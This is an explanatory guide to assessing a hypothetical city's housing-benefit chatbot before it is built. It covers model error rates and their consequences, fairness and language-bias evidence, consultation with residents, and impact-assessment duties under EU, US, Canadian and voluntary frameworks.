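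The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been random, it would have got 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly. A benefits chatbot that failed in this way would serve most residents reliably but give everyone with a certain unusual problem the same wrong answer, even if they asked again.

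Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8% of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. Such mistakes are worrying for housing benefit, where one unusual detail can change what a person is owed.

These percentages are more useful as a warning that a model can score well on one try and still be inconsistent. They are not forecasts for the invented chatbot, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers in the final test came from misreading images. Individuals working without tools also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions (one per family) correctly.

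Estimates can also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 83.4% on the 16-try measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Scores also depend on the model's settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering, so a city that plans to pay for the cheaper setting should not rely on the score for the expensive one.

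For a chatbot that gives advice, it also matters what the model does when it does not know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or refusals to guess. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

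The 59% is a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 20, a model with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 12, and a model with a rate of 4% gives a wrong answer to about one. The second model would send more residents to the telephone, which costs the council money, but it would mislead far fewer of them.

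A newer model can be worse on the measure that matters most to an application. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked above Argon overall but had a higher hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts when answering questions about software. If the city's supplier replaces the model, the city needs a new estimate of performance.

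Most of the city's questions will be about rules that the city supplies to the model, so a test of working with documents is more relevant than a test of memory. The GDP.pdf test uses long professional documents and counts a task as passed only if the answer meets every criterion set by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model passed 33.2% of tasks in September. Those documents are probably much harder than a page about housing benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will answer correctly just because it has the right text.

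The city should therefore give its estimate as a dated range for a named model at a named setting. Before building, the city could also test that model on 200 past questions and have an officer mark the answers. If all 200 were right, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or 300 wrong answers a month. If the model is the only weak point, it may be worth waiting six months and trying again, but waiting will not fix out-of-date council web pages.

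### From wrong answers to missed payments

Suppose the invented city returned to its manager's original idea and let a model answer everything. If the 400 enquiries the team read are typical, the 20,000 monthly questions would include 8,000 about the progress of a claim, 6,000 about documents, 4,000 about how the rules apply and 2,000 urgent ones about appeals, arrears or eviction. The team assumes that the model would be wrong on 3% of the questions about progress and documents, 8% of those about the rules and 12% of the urgent ones. It would then give 240 + 180 + 320 + 240 = 980 wrong answers a month, or 4.9% of the total.

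The team also assumes that residents would fail to notice half of the wrong answers, which leaves 490 unnoticed. If one in ten of those led to a missed payment or deadline, there would be 49 such cases a month. The table shows how this figure changes with the design.

| Design | Answers the model writes | Wrong answers residents receive | Unnoticed | Missed payments or deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
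| The model answers everything | 20,000 | 980 | 490 | 49 |
| A better model makes half as many errors | 20,000 | 490 | 245 | About 25 |
| Staff check every answer and catch 80% of errors | 20,000 | 196 | 98 | About 10 |
| The model answers only questions about the rules | 4,000 | 320 | 160 | 16 |
| The same, and staff catch 80% of errors | 4,000 | 64 | 32 | About 3 |

Halving the errors might not halve the harm, because people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. If residents failed to notice 70% of the better model's errors instead of 50%, there would be about 34 missed payments or deadlines, not 25.

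In this example, narrowing the scope helps more than using the better model, even though the model still answers some of the hardest questions. But the table counts only answers that the model writes. The other 16,000 questions go to web pages, fixed texts and staff, which can also be wrong. The model also has to sort the questions correctly. If it mistook 2% of the urgent ones for ordinary questions about the rules, 40 people a month would get a generated answer when they needed a person.

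The team should also compare these figures with what happens now. Saxena and colleagues ask whether a system frequently adds to the existing risk. If call-centre staff currently answered 3% of the same questions wrongly, with the same consequences, people would already be missing 30 payments or deadlines a month. The first design would add 19, and the narrower one might reduce the total, depending on how well the web pages and staff handled everything else.

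The team can calculate the accuracy it needs by working backwards from the harm the council will accept. If the council will accept at most ten missed payments or deadlines a month from the model's answers, then under the same assumptions it can tolerate 200 wrong answers a month. That is 1% of 20,000 answers but 5% of 4,000, so narrowing the scope lowers the accuracy needed from 99% to 95%.

The assumed accuracy on questions about the rules is only 92%, so the narrower design still falls short unless staff check the drafts. They would have to catch at least 120 of the 320 wrong ones, or three in eight. At two minutes each, checking 4,000 drafts would take about 133 hours a month, less than one full-time post. Before relying on this check, the call centre could slip known errors into a batch of drafts and count how many its staff find.

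## Fairness questions before there is a system to test

If the invented city let a model answer everything, it would expect about 980 wrong answers a month. That estimate doesn't show who would receive them. Suppose 15% of the questions are not in English, and the model gets 4% of the English questions wrong and 10% of the others. The 17,000 English questions produce 680 wrong answers, and the other 3,000 produce 300. The overall error rate is still 4.9%, but the non-English questions account for about 31% of the errors.

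The resulting losses could be even more uneven. The earlier estimate assumed that residents would fail to notice half of the wrong answers, and that one in ten of the unnoticed errors would lead to a missed payment or deadline. Residents who cannot read the council's English web pages have less to check an answer against. If they failed to notice 70% of the wrong answers they received, they would have 21 of the 55 missed payments or deadlines (38%).

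Nobody can replace these assumptions with measurements until the chatbot exists. But the city can already settle which groups to ask about, what result it would accept as fair and who makes that decision. It can also ask whether it has chosen a fair problem to solve.

### Differences that matter for the task

The city could group residents in many ways. A difference between groups deserves attention if it affects what people ask, what they are entitled to, how well they can judge an answer or what they can do with it. The city can learn a lot about these differences from its claim records, its interpreter bookings and the staff who deal with residents.

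| Difference | Why it matters for housing benefit | What the city can settle before building |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The model may make more mistakes, and residents may be unable to check them | Which languages to support, and which texts a person will translate |
| Household | Unusual rules may apply to lodgers or to grandparents raising children | Whether the council's own pages cover these households |
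| Income | Irregular earnings make an entitlement harder to work out | Whether these questions go straight to an officer |
| Disability | Some residents rely on software that reads the screen aloud | What the contract requires of the chat window |

Race and sex do not affect anyone's entitlement to housing benefit, so they should not affect a model's answer about it. Reviewers still have to consider them, because a model may answer differently because of an irrelevant name or dialect.

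### What would count as a fair result

One option is to require equal error rates, meaning the same percentage of wrong answers in every language. Cutting the rate for languages other than English from 10% to 4% would prevent 180 wrong answers a month. But the rates would also be equal if the English rate rose to 10%, which would add 1,020 wrong answers a month and help nobody. Offering the chatbot only in English would avoid all 300 wrong answers in other languages, but residents who use those languages would have no chatbot.

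Equal benefit is closer to what the city wants. It requires that residents in different groups be equally likely to receive the money they are entitled to. A correct answer in Somali is of little use if it leads to a form that exists only in English. People also differ in what they think to ask. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), simulated people accumulated more wealth when a model responded to prompts from men, or from people with more financial knowledge or more experience of AI. A chatbot that asked every resident the same few questions about their household would depend less on how well residents worded their first question. However, to measure equal benefit, the city would have to find out what happened to people after the chat, which takes much longer than marking answers.

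A more modest standard is that the new service should be no worse than the present one. Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*, took this approach at Purdue University, where a model scored about 1,200 students' statements for a summer research programme and a coordinator then drew up the shortlist. Human graders are inconsistent too, they argue, so the model and coordinator together should be at least as fair and consistent as the earlier human-only process. This standard is reasonable, but they could not know whether they had met it, because they compared the model's scores with human ones only informally and left an audit of different groups of applicants to future work.

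These standards can conflict. Suppose call-centre staff now wrongly answer 2% of English questions and 9% of other questions, or about 3% overall. The chatbot would give both groups more wrong answers than staff do, but it might still look like progress on fairness because it would narrow the gap between the groups from seven percentage points to six.

Engineers can estimate these numbers, but deciding how much extra error one group should bear to save the city money is a political choice. The elected council should make it before anyone sees results. Otherwise the team could pick whichever standard the finished chatbot happened to meet.

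### Unfairness in the choice of problem

All of these standards take the task as given, but the task itself can be unfair. Saxena and colleagues warn that some fairness problems are inherent in how a team frames the task, and that technical corrections to badly biased data can make the bias worse.

The best-known example comes from US health care, where health systems used commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. Such tools were used on more than 200 million people, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examined one that used predicted costs as a measure of need. Because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients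 with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm could predict costs well and still be unfair, so testing its accuracy on costs would not have exposed the problem. Someone who knew about unequal access to care could have raised it before anyone wrote code. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now has reviewers ask whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy (a stand-in) for patients' needs. A reviewer could have guessed the direction of the bias but hardly its size, which Obermeyer and colleagues needed health data to work out. Their figures come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

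The invented city has already made a similar mistake. It chose what to build by reading 400 enquiries, treating contact with the council as a measure of need. Residents who speak little English, distrust officials or have never heard of the benefit rarely get in touch, so their problems hardly appear among the 400. Far more than 15% of the people who need help may need it in another language. The city could look for the residents it missed by comparing the number of claims from each neighbourhood with the number of low-income tenants there.

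A team can also change the problem for practical reasons without noticing that it has made a choice about fairness. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a case at a large US company, where one of the researchers worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to dealers. A manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads.

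The team first defined a good lead as someone whom a particular dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions. It then turned to credit scores, which it had for about 10% of its leads. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team defined "quality" as a score above 500. The scores came as ranges, many of which straddled 500, and the models did little better there than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

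Matching people to dealers would have given most people some chance of a loan, but it would have repeated any prejudices the dealers had shown. The 500 threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually overlooked, but it would have excluded everyone below it, including people like those the dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer.

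They found that nobody on the project explicitly debated the question. The lack of data and the cost of buying more influenced the outcome far more. A review at the start would have examined the matching problem but missed the credit-score threshold. The invented city should therefore reopen its review whenever the team changes what the system predicts or how it measures success.

### Bias in text that contains no false statement

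CarCorp's model placed people above or below a cutoff, so reviewers could have counted its mistakes for each group. An LLM application writes free text, and one correct answer can be far more useful than another. Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Ahead*, observe that unfairness can lie in tone, framing or omissions, which standard fairness measures do not capture. They judged 4,500 answers that three small models gave to prompts on sensitive subjects such as mental health and religion. The answers were often factually correct but frequently took no account of how delicate the subject was.

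Searching for offensive language would miss much of this. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about childhood obesity and found no stigmatising language in their general advice. They then described two ten-year-olds who differed only in household income and asked which was more likely to become obese. The chatbots chose the low-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Poverty is associated with obesity in the population, so these answers have some statistical basis. But the prompts specified that all other conditions were equal, and a parent could easily read such an answer as a judgement on the family.

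Counting refusals can also miss unequal treatment. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) recorded no refusals for any of eight identity groups, but career advice differed in warmth between the groups.

The fairness of advice is especially hard to judge, because different people may legitimately need different advice. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) dealt with this in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* by asking for help with job negotiations on behalf of invented candidates who differed only in gender. In the larger of their two experiments, four models answered 80,000 queries in which only first names and pronouns signalled gender. All four recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. When ranking 25 terms of employment by importance, the models tended to place remote work and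 parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation help higher for men, although the queries contained nothing about anyone's family.

Someone who read the advice to just one candidate would probably have found it sensible. Unequal advice could be just as hard to notice in a housing benefit chatbot. If the city's rules took childcare costs into account and the chatbot mentioned this to mothers more often than to fathers, some fathers would lose money even though everything it told them was true. The team can reduce this risk at the design stage by keeping names out of the text the model receives and having the chatbot ask everyone whether they pay for childcare.

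Researchers can get different results depending on how they signal a person's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice, and indicated race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared more favourable to Black users with some of these cues and less favourable with others. Born and colleagues found higher salaries for men both when they stated the candidate's gender and when they only implied it, which makes their result more convincing. But they used only stereotypically white names in the larger experiment, so the pattern may differ for other groups.

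### Evidence on language and dialect

An assumed error rate of 10% for questions in other languages needs some support. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test with 1,000 items in each of nine languages, offers a rough guide. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. On the multiple-choice and logic questions, the five proprietary models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which included English. The city's assumed gap of six points is slightly wider than the largest of these gaps, and newer models may do better.

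The accuracy gap between languages depends heavily on the model. Two open models in *HealMed* had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.0% and 65.3%, but gaps of 26.8 and 9.7 points. "Non-English" is also too broad a category. Averaged across all 14 models, accuracy was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, but 28.9 points lower in Zulu. GPT-4o, an older model, also refused 2% of open-ended questions in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused none in either language.

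A model can also write fluently in someone's language but describe the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They used English and Chinese versions of each prompt and labelled all 2,520 responses by hand. When they told the models to give only one answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used US rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used China's.

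Asking for a direct and concise answer had much less effect than insisting on a single answer. The invented city can therefore keep its answers short, but its instructions should name the city. Together with the local rules, the city's name would probably prevent most of these mistakes, because the models in the experiment were given no location.

People who write in imperfect English may face a smaller disadvantage. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of proficiency, then gave 5,000 of the results to 34 open-weight models. They rated the prompts from one to four on qualities such as spelling and organisation. A one-point improvement in a single quality was associated with a response rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. The tasks all involved writing, and another model did most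 of the rating, so the result is only indirect evidence about benefit questions.

The figures for dialect are larger but harder to interpret. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and reworded them in African American or Singaporean English. Accuracy fell by 7 to 20 points on one general-knowledge test. Any rewording would probably have caused some of that fall, because the models started with every answer right and could not improve. The models included small and older ones, such as Gemma-2B.

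The city cannot tell from this evidence how its own chatbot will treat Somali speakers, but it can plan a test to find out. If it tries a model on 200 typical past questions, only about 30 will be in languages other than English. Even if the model's true error rate in those languages were 10%, it would have about an 18% chance of getting no more than one of the 30 wrong and appearing to do as well as in English. If the 30 covered six languages, each would have only about five questions, which is far too few. The city should plan to collect a couple of hundred questions in each main language. Fluent speakers should write or correct them, because in *HealMed* expert corrections to machine translations changed scores by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu.

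### Involving the people affected

The people in Passi and Barocas's account of CarCorp are managers, analysts and data scientists, and no borrower helps decide what makes a good lead. The people a system will affect often know things about its setting that the team does not, and they can share this knowledge before there is anything to test. A tenant might explain that her 12-year-old son reads the council's letters to her. The city would then have to consider what the chatbot might reveal to a child about the family's debts.

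For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), researchers interviewed civil society organisations in India about health chatbots. The organisations wanted chatbots to handle different dialects and direct people to nearby care. They also said that users, particularly women, might find it easier to ask a chatbot a sensitive question than to ask their family. The researchers therefore kept reproductive health among the subjects they tested, though a team that worried only about causing offence might have removed it.

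*AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* uses the algorithm that treated cost as a proxy for need to argue that public-health AI needs people who understand health inequalities and community engagement. Patients might well have spotted the flaw, since they know why they miss appointments, but only if someone had told them that the algorithm would rank people by cost. If asked whether they would like "better-targeted care", they would have agreed, and the developers would have learned nothing useful.

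A consultation can also be token. The city could sign its contract first, invite a few tenants who already know the council and then cite their attendance as approval. That may be worse than no consultation, because officials can answer later complaints by saying that tenants were consulted. Even a sincere consultation takes time from people who may have little to spare, and a dozen tenants cannot represent everyone who rents a home.

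The city can partly answer this objection by consulting before it signs anything, paying people for their time, and working through advice centres that see residents who never contact the council. It can also publish each recommendation with the city's reply. If no recommendation changed the plan, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the consultation was a formality. Tenants can explain how a wrong answer would harm them and who would help them put it right, although they cannot tell the city whether a model will get 4% or 10% of answers wrong in Somali.

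The stronger reply is to give participants something to decide. If the city has money for 60 human translations of its fixed texts, it could translate ten texts into six languages or 30 texts into two. Tenants are better placed than engineers to make that choice. They may well disagree, as the Indian organisations sometimes did, and speakers of the less common languages could easily lose the vote. The council would still have to decide whether that outcome was fair and take responsibility for it.

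## Reviews required by law, standards and company rules

A council could carry out every check described so far without any law requiring it. The main European duty to assess such applications begins on 2 December 2027 and covers only certain uses. The assessment is due just before launch, when most of the design is settled. The US and Canadian governments require assessments from their own federal bodies but not from cities. The reviews that come earliest in a project are mostly voluntary or internal to a company.

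### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most of these serve purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who receives public benefits. Before first using such a system, some deployers must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers rights such as privacy, equal treatment and access to social assistance.

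*Article 27* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life or health insurance. It exempts systems for critical infrastructure. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with AI is using a high-risk system but does not have to do this assessment.

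The deployer has to describe six things:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people whom this use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

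This list has large gaps as an up-front review. A deployer does not have to show that the system meets a need, compare it with a simpler solution or explain why the benefits justify the risks, so a city could fill in all six parts honestly and still have chosen the wrong product. The last item covers what happens after something has gone wrong.

Article 27 sets no score or pass mark. The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for its approval. A worrying assessment doesn't stop a launch by itself, though it could prompt the authority to investigate. Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documents through the authority if they need them for their work. Deployers that are public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in an EU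 database.

A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, or rely on one already done by the provider. This saves work, but the earlier assessment may not fit the new setting. For example, the second city to buy a chatbot may have tenants who speak different languages and no evening telephone line. If the deployer finds that any of the six descriptions is out of date, it must correct that description.

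The European Commission is still preparing the template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Its draft, announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* on 16 November 2026, follows the six parts of Article 27 and is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission has also invited deployers to try the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final.

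Article 27 doesn't specify how to rate a risk either. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers advice to EU-funded researchers, though it is not official EU guidance. It starts with planning, scoping and identifying risks, then covers analysing and managing them. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for the same audience that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. With a benefits chatbot, averaging could hide the main problem by making a grave risk to someone's housing look moderate when combined with several small risks to other rights.

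### The overlap with data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires EU organisations to carry out a data protection impact assessment before handling personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. If an organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act originally required the fundamental rights impact assessment to "complement" the data protection impact assessment. Under the amended wording in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the deployer may refer to or copy the relevant passage of the data protection assessment where it already meets one of the obligations.

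EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights and human-rights groups that opposed the amendments, accepts that this could avoid duplication. But the groups worry that deployers will declare the data protection assessment sufficient and skip the rest. They argue that, in practice, most organisations focus that assessment on data security, although AI can also damage rights in ways unrelated to personal data.

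The housing-benefit chatbot illustrates their point. It could give the wrong appeal deadline to a resident who asks an anonymous question, even if the city protects the resident's data perfectly. The city must still consider this harm under the amended wording, but a busy official copying from a form about data could easily miss it.

### Which benefits chatbots count as high-risk

Annex III covers AI that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list housing benefits as essential. They also state that a system intended only to evaluate eligibility is high-risk even if someone else makes the decision.

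The draft gives two examples of chatbots for case handlers who decide claims. The first answers a handler's legal questions about a particular application. It is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision. The second supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age. It is exempt as long as the handler reviews the information, because Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks.

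Neither example describes a chatbot for claimants, so the invented city has to apply the general rule. Its chatbot probably falls outside the high-risk category because it explains published rules, has no access to claims and never predicts whether one will succeed. The sorting of urgent questions probably falls outside it too, since the European Commission excludes systems that only indicate who should assess an application.

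A small change could move the chatbot into the high-risk category. Suppose it asked about income, rent and household, and then replied, "You qualify for €310 a month." The city would be unwise to rely on the argument that this was only information because an officer would still make the final decision. The draft's definition of evaluating eligibility is broad enough to include the level of benefit, and residents told they did not qualify might never apply.

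The team makes these choices during problem definition, so it needs to consider the classification then, even though the assessment comes later. Sorting systems by purpose gives the city a good reason to limit what the chatbot does, but also a reason to describe its purpose narrowly and overlook how people actually use it. If benefits officers began typing real cases into the public chatbot before deciding them, they would be using it much like the high-risk example.

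The legal category also leaves out some systems that can cause harm. The city's narrower chatbot would probably fall outside it, but could still cause the 16 missed payments or deadlines a month estimated earlier if nobody checked its answers.

Some exemptions cover tasks that sound procedural but still deserve scrutiny. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists tools that translate foreign-language applications among those that may qualify. A translation mistake about who lives in a household could change an entitlement, and such mistakes would affect applicants who do not write in the official language. The firm also notes that no system that profiles people can use the exemption.

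A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its reasons before launch and register the system in the EU database. The Omnibus kept this duty but shortened the public entry. EDRi point out that the provider no longer has to publish why it considers its system exempt. Regulators can still request the reasons, but a tenants' organisation checking the database would learn only that the provider had claimed an exemption.

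### A deadline that moved by sixteen months

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi argues that the EU should have supplied guidance and resources instead of extending the period without safeguards.

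A high-risk system that enters service before 2 December 2027 is generally exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Summaries of this provision differ. The law firm Cooley lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems generally, while McCann FitzGerald applies it only to systems in use before December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's reading fits the text better because the 2030 date appears in the paragraph about existing systems. A city that followed Cooley's summary could launch a high-risk chatbot in 2028 without first completing a required assessment.

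On that reading, a high-risk chatbot that enters service on 1 December 2027 could run for 32 months before the city had to comply, while one that enters service a day later would need an assessment first. EDRi warns that the deadline encourages providers to launch early. Launching early may bring less benefit for LLM applications than for other software, since suppliers often replace models and a city may want to add functions. Either could count as a significant design change, depending on how it affected the system.

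The delay did not affect the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, which Cooley notes has applied since 2 August 2026. An organisation can write such a notice without examining the application's purpose or its errors.

### US federal agencies and Colorado

The US rules closest to Article 27 apply to the federal government's own use of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety, housing or access to important government services.

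Before deploying high-impact AI, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the plan for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk in writing.

These requirements fill two of the gaps in Article 27. The agency has to state what benefit it expects, and a named person has to take responsibility for going ahead. But both reviewers work for the agency that wants the system, and the memorandum does not require the agency to publish the assessment.

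The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, which adds contract terms about truthfulness and ideological neutrality to purchases of language models. Neither memorandum is binding on city governments.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, would have required private companies and public bodies to assess any AI system they used as a substantial factor in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and essential government services. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, performance and foreseeable risks of discrimination. Organizations would have had to repeat it every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and the state's attorney general could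 have demanded a copy.

Colorado's 2024 law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 while they argued over a rewrite. Many guides still describe the 2024 text. It is useful as a model of what a state might require, but organisations in Colorado should take their duties and dates from the current statute.

### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

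Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people, or to support the officials who make them. A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes into production. The government's instructions recommend completing it at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers match the finished system.

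Some questions measure risk, covering topics such as the reasons for automating, the people affected, how long the effects of a decision last, whether anyone can reverse it, and where the data comes from. Each answer adds points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum.

Other questions measure mitigation, such as consultation, testing for bias and ways to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score determines the level.

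| Final score | Impact level | Can the system decide without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Yes |
| 26–50% | II | Yes |
| 51–75% | III | No, a person must make the final decision |
| 76–100% | IV | No, a person must make the final decision |

Suppose a federal department planned a system to recommend decisions on housing claims, and its raw score was 56%. With 79% of the mitigation points, the score would stay at 56%, which is level III, and a human would have to make the decision. With 80%, the score would fall to 47.6% (0.85 × 56), which is level II, and the department could let the system decide alone. One extra safeguard on the form could therefore change the level.

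The deduction is limited, however. A system with a raw score of 60% would still score 51% with perfect mitigation, so the department could not avoid level III by promising more safeguards. A high score brings further conditions, including review by outside experts, closer human involvement and approval at a more senior level, but it does not forbid the system.

A fixed formula makes departments' answers easier to compare, and publication lets outsiders challenge them. But the score is only as reliable as the judgements behind it, and the project team makes most of those. Adding up points also lets many harmless features offset one dangerous one. The European method avoids this by not using averages. The score is more useful for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs than for deciding whether to build it.

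### Voluntary standards

The NIST framework is voluntary. Under its MAP function, an organisation establishes the system's setting and likely effects, categorises the system, compares its capabilities and costs with suitable benchmarks, and examines risks from all components, including those bought from others. The organisation does not have to share the results with outsiders.

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confidently stated falsehoods, harmful bias and people relying too much on a system, and it suggests more than 200 actions. The invented city would need to select the risks and actions relevant to its benefits chatbot, or its team could spend time on irrelevant dangers such as help with chemical weapons.

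ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment for an AI system. It covers when to assess, who should take part, which foreseeable uses and misuses to consider and how to record the effects on individuals and society. It contains recommendations, so an organisation cannot be certified against it. Auditors can certify an organisation against a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI, including a process for impact assessments.

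A buyer can make voluntary standards compulsory by writing them into a contract. The invented city could require its contractor to supply an assessment that follows ISO/IEC 42005 before it approves the design. The city should specify what has to be decided in the assessment, because a contractor could follow the recommended headings and still conclude that its own product was suitable.

### Rules that companies set

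Microsoft's internal rules apply earlier in a project than any of the laws. Its 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires teams to complete the impact assessment while defining the product, before development starts. They must update it at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

Microsoft treats a use as sensitive, and sends it to a specialist office for review, if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office can impose restrictions or advise against a project, so its review has more force than a form that stays with the project team. These rules bind Microsoft's staff but not its customers.

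Companies that sell access to models also impose conditions on their customers. Under the Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025, high-risk consumer uses include legal guidance and decisions about housing eligibility. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the model's advice before it reaches the consumer, and Anthropic's customer must disclose that AI helped produce it.

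OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing and essential government services without human review.

These conditions don't require a written assessment, but they could affect the invented city's budget more than any of the laws. Explaining how benefit rules apply to someone's circumstances might count as legal guidance under Anthropic's policy. The city would then need a qualified professional to do the 133 hours of checking a month estimated earlier. OpenAI's policy might not require this if local law lets people give benefits advice without a licence and officers still decide every claim.

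The team should read the supplier's current policy before settling the design, and ask the supplier in writing how it applies. A supplier can withdraw access from a customer that breaks its conditions, and can change those conditions far more quickly than a legislature can change a law.

### Timing and consequences compared

| Review | Who must do it | When | Who sees it | What follows from a bad result |
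|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | Regulator; rights bodies on request; summary in a database | No automatic consequence |
| US, M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Before deployment | Reviewer and senior official in the agency | Fix it, obtain a waiver or stop |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Before production; also advised at the start of design | The public | More safeguards and senior approval |
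| Colorado, 2024 text | Deployers of AI in important decisions | At deployment, then yearly | Attorney general on request | Duty to manage the risk of discrimination |
| NIST, MAP | Nobody | Early, then as things change | The organisation decides | Decision on whether to proceed |
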